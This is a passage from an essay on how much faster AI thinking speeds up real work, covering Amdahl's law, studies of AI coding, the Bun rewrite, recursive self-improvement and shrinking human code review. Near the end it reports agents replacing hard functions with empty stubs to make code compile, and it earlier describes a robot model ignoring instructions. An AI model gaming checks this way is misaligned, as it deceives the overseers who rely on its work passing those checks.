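The essay argues that a robot needs quick reactions, a long memory of the conversation and careful thought at the same time, and that existing models manage each of these but not all three together. It also points out that no program can yet compress 10⁹ bits a second of mixed sensory data into tokens in real time.

Adding a sense does not guarantee that a model will use it. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models pictures and text that contradicted each other. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but the shift was only 11% to 82% as large as an ideal observer's, and many answers copied the text. In another experiment, a robot-control model completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction indicated what to do. When the scene's layout also indicated a task and the instruction conflicted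 with it, the model never followed the instruction. It had apparently learned in training that it could ignore instructions when the layout indicated a task.

### Copies that learn from different data

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that identical digital models can share what they learn much faster than people can. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, compute how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. People can also divide up the reading, but they then have to explain to each other what they learned. Hinton calls human education "a slow and painful process".

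For example, suppose one copy calculates from its data that a particular weight should rise by 0.03, and another calculates 0.01. Both copies raise it by the average, 0.02, and remain identical. This works because the weight does the same job in each copy. Two models that learned separately from different starting points may use the same weight for unrelated purposes, so averaging their weights would usually produce a model that doesn't work. Even when copies start out identical, their changes can interfere with each other if they learn for long between exchanges.

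Copies of an AI model can exchange far more data than speech could carry. A full set of changes for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is about 10¹² bits. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 900 years to say it aloud. Most of those bits are probably not useful knowledge, so the comparison exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other.

Developers already use this method to train large models. They divide the training data among many groups of chips, each running a copy of the model, and combine the changes after each step. Hinton says this lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. He is right at least about the amount of text. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that people take in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model trains on.

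After training, the copies usually stop learning together. The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed, so what one copy learns while helping a customer remains in that session's context window. The developer can collect such sessions and train a new version on them, but the other copies learn nothing from them until that version comes out. Some smaller systems do learn together after deployment. For example, Google's phone keyboard has improved its word predictions by having each phone train the model on its owner's typing and send back only the changes to the model, which Google averages. Copies of a large model can leave each other written notes, but each copy has to read them, and they take up space in its context window.

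## What faster thinking achieves when other steps stay slow

A mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person finishes a task 100 times as fast only if the task consists entirely of thinking. Most work also includes steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as growing cells in a dish, running a test program or waiting for a manager's approval. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, but it applies to any task whose steps follow one another:

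**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and 50 of experiments. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the thinking to half a day, but the experiments still take 50 days, so the project is only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 90 of the 100 days, the same speedup cuts the project to 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast.

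| Share of time accelerated (p) | Speed-up at s = 10 | At s = 100 | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Each hardware doubling that Bostrom described therefore speeds up the project less than the one before. When p is 0.9, the first doubling of thinking speed makes the project about 80% faster, while the sixth, from 32 to 64 times human speed, makes it only about 12% faster.

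The law describes how long one project takes. A fast worker who starts other projects while waiting can finish many more in a year, even if each still takes at least ten days.

### Writing code and releasing it

Software development is a good test because AI has sped up one step, writing code, and the other steps leave records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended.

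| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer told MIT Sloan, where he teaches, that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. That would make s about 100 for those tasks, yet releases rose by only 30%. If we take the 2.8-fold rise in commits as s, Amdahl's law matches the observed rise in releases when p is about 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This estimate is rough because commits measure how much developers produce, not how long they take.

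Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that follows coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below one means that extra code helps little unless people also spend more effort reviewing and releasing it. The gains shrank again when software reached users. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

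Speed and parallel work both contributed to the increase in commits. Autocomplete, which mostly speeds up a programmer's own typing, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding unattended agents, which free the programmer to do something else, brought it to 180%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month, and the company gave them AI tools with no spending limit. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

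AI may not account for all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with the output of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, though other methods give much smaller ones, and developers chose when to adopt. The extra work does seem to have been real. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

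AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company still produced more because each change needed less of a developer's time, and developers could probably keep more changes under way at once. This was possible because AI labour was cheap. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $856 per developer per month, about 20 times its level nine months earlier but still far below a programmer's salary.

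### Translating Bun in 11 days

The gains can be much larger when a computer can check the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines of code by hand. He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents did a task and others reviewed and corrected their work.

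If the estimate of a year is right, the project went about 33 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the steps that stayed at human pace can have taken up at most about 3% of the original time. That was possible because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked regardless of the program's language. The agents were also copying a finished program, so they had few design decisions to make.

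Most of the speed came from running many agents in parallel. Up to 64 ran at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or about 20 per agent. If a line is about ten tokens, each agent produced only three or four tokens of finished code a second, far below leading models' writing speed. Many of the agents were reviewing rather than writing code, and the others also had to read and reason.

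Much of the 11 days went to steps other than writing code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days and spent about 12 hours fixing compiler errors. After the first full test run, they needed another two days to cut failing test files from 972 to 23, and a day and a half more to pass every test on Linux. Some tests took more than a minute. The machine's disk was so slow that a single search command could stop all the agents for minutes, and it ran out of space several times.

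Low cost mattered in a different way, because the realistic alternative was no rewrite at all. Sumner had ruled out a manual rewrite, since it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, and nobody tested his estimate of the manual effort. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already ships the Rust version to customers.

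### AI that improves AI

Faster thinking could matter most in AI research, because a faster AI might help build a better one, which would then do the next round of research even faster. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark argues that each version of Claude might build the next without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "we are not there yet", but reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work.

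Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong this feedback would have to be to keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their estimate links three quantities:

1. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a model trained with the same computation scores about 4.5 points higher.
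2. Each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by some percentage.
3. More productive research improves algorithms in roughly the same proportion, judging from recent years, when research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both about tripled annually.

If each point adds about 15% to research productivity, one doubling of efficiency leads to another, and progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, by spreading the fourfold gain from the survey of Anthropic's staff over the 16 points that the company's models had gained since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency leads to further gains of about 48%, then 25%, then 13%, so the feedback adds to progress but dies away. To reach 15% per point, researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

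The 9% is probably too high for that period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. But it is an average over the period, and the benefit seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

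Computing time could limit how much faster thinking speeds up AI research. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast still has to wait for a test model to train, and extra copies of that researcher have to share the same chips. Nobody knows how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. One attempt to measure this from changes in the price of labour and computing was inconclusive.

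The same limit applies inside a training run. If the run depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the total cost can't fall below the cost of the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, each ending when the improved part no longer accounts for much of the cost.

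Their estimate leaves out research on hardware, where the slow steps are longer. A fast AI might design a better chip in days, but a factory would still need months to make it, and a new factory takes years to build. Data centres also need land, power and permission. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's slow scenario, as The Decoder describes it, includes shortages of energy and chips, though the company considers it unlikely because it sees no sign that progress is levelling off. Better AI also brings in revenue that can buy more chips, a second feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe but have not yet estimated.

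### Why the slow share can shrink

Amdahl's law is easy to misuse, because p describes how people do a task today, and a fast mind could reorganise the work so that less of it has to wait. Sumner did some of this for his agents by banning slow commands, running the compiler once at the start of each round instead of after every fix, and dividing Bun into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster.

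A fast mind could also think harder about which experiments to run. In the project with 90 days of thinking and 10 of experiments, if better choices halved the experiments needed, the speed-up would rise from about 9 times to 17 times. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such choices. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview's research decisions were better than people's 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

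Simulation can replace some experiments. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom notes that researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain to see what happens, which would be far harder in a living brain. But researchers can trust a simulation only where they know the underlying facts, and learning those facts may require the slow experiments it was meant to replace.

The software studies also suggest that p can change. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Demirer and colleagues found that the newer agents helped with later stages of the work as well as with writing code. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. Better models may explain part of that rise, because the study could not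 separate their effect from the effect of practice.

These gains are still a few-fold at most. The reply shows that a speed-up calculated from today's p is not a permanent limit, but anyone who expects a 100-fold gain has to explain how nearly every slow step will disappear.

### The effect on human review

Human approval is one of the slow steps, and it is often included deliberately. Suppose an AI does 100 hours of human work in one hour, and a person needs 10 hours to check the result. With a full check, the whole process takes 11 hours, so the speed-up falls from 100 times to about 9 times. If the reviewer spends only one hour, the process takes two hours, but 90% of the work goes unchecked.

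The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

He and colleagues measured what happened when a company kept up its pace. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers compensated for the decline, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

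The pattern is less clear in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of why their rate is low.

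Less human review has not yet caused an obvious drop in code quality. At He and colleagues' company, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. However, that measure would miss security flaws and working code that will be hard to maintain.

In the Bun project, full human review would have cancelled most of the gain. The translation added more than a million lines, and a person who spent five seconds on each would have needed about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Sumner instead had two AI reviewers check every change and tell the agents what to fix, while he read samples of the output and looked for patterns. He noticed that some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get code to compile, and he stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. A person can supervise a much faster system this way, as long as its mistakes form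 a pattern that is visible in the samples.
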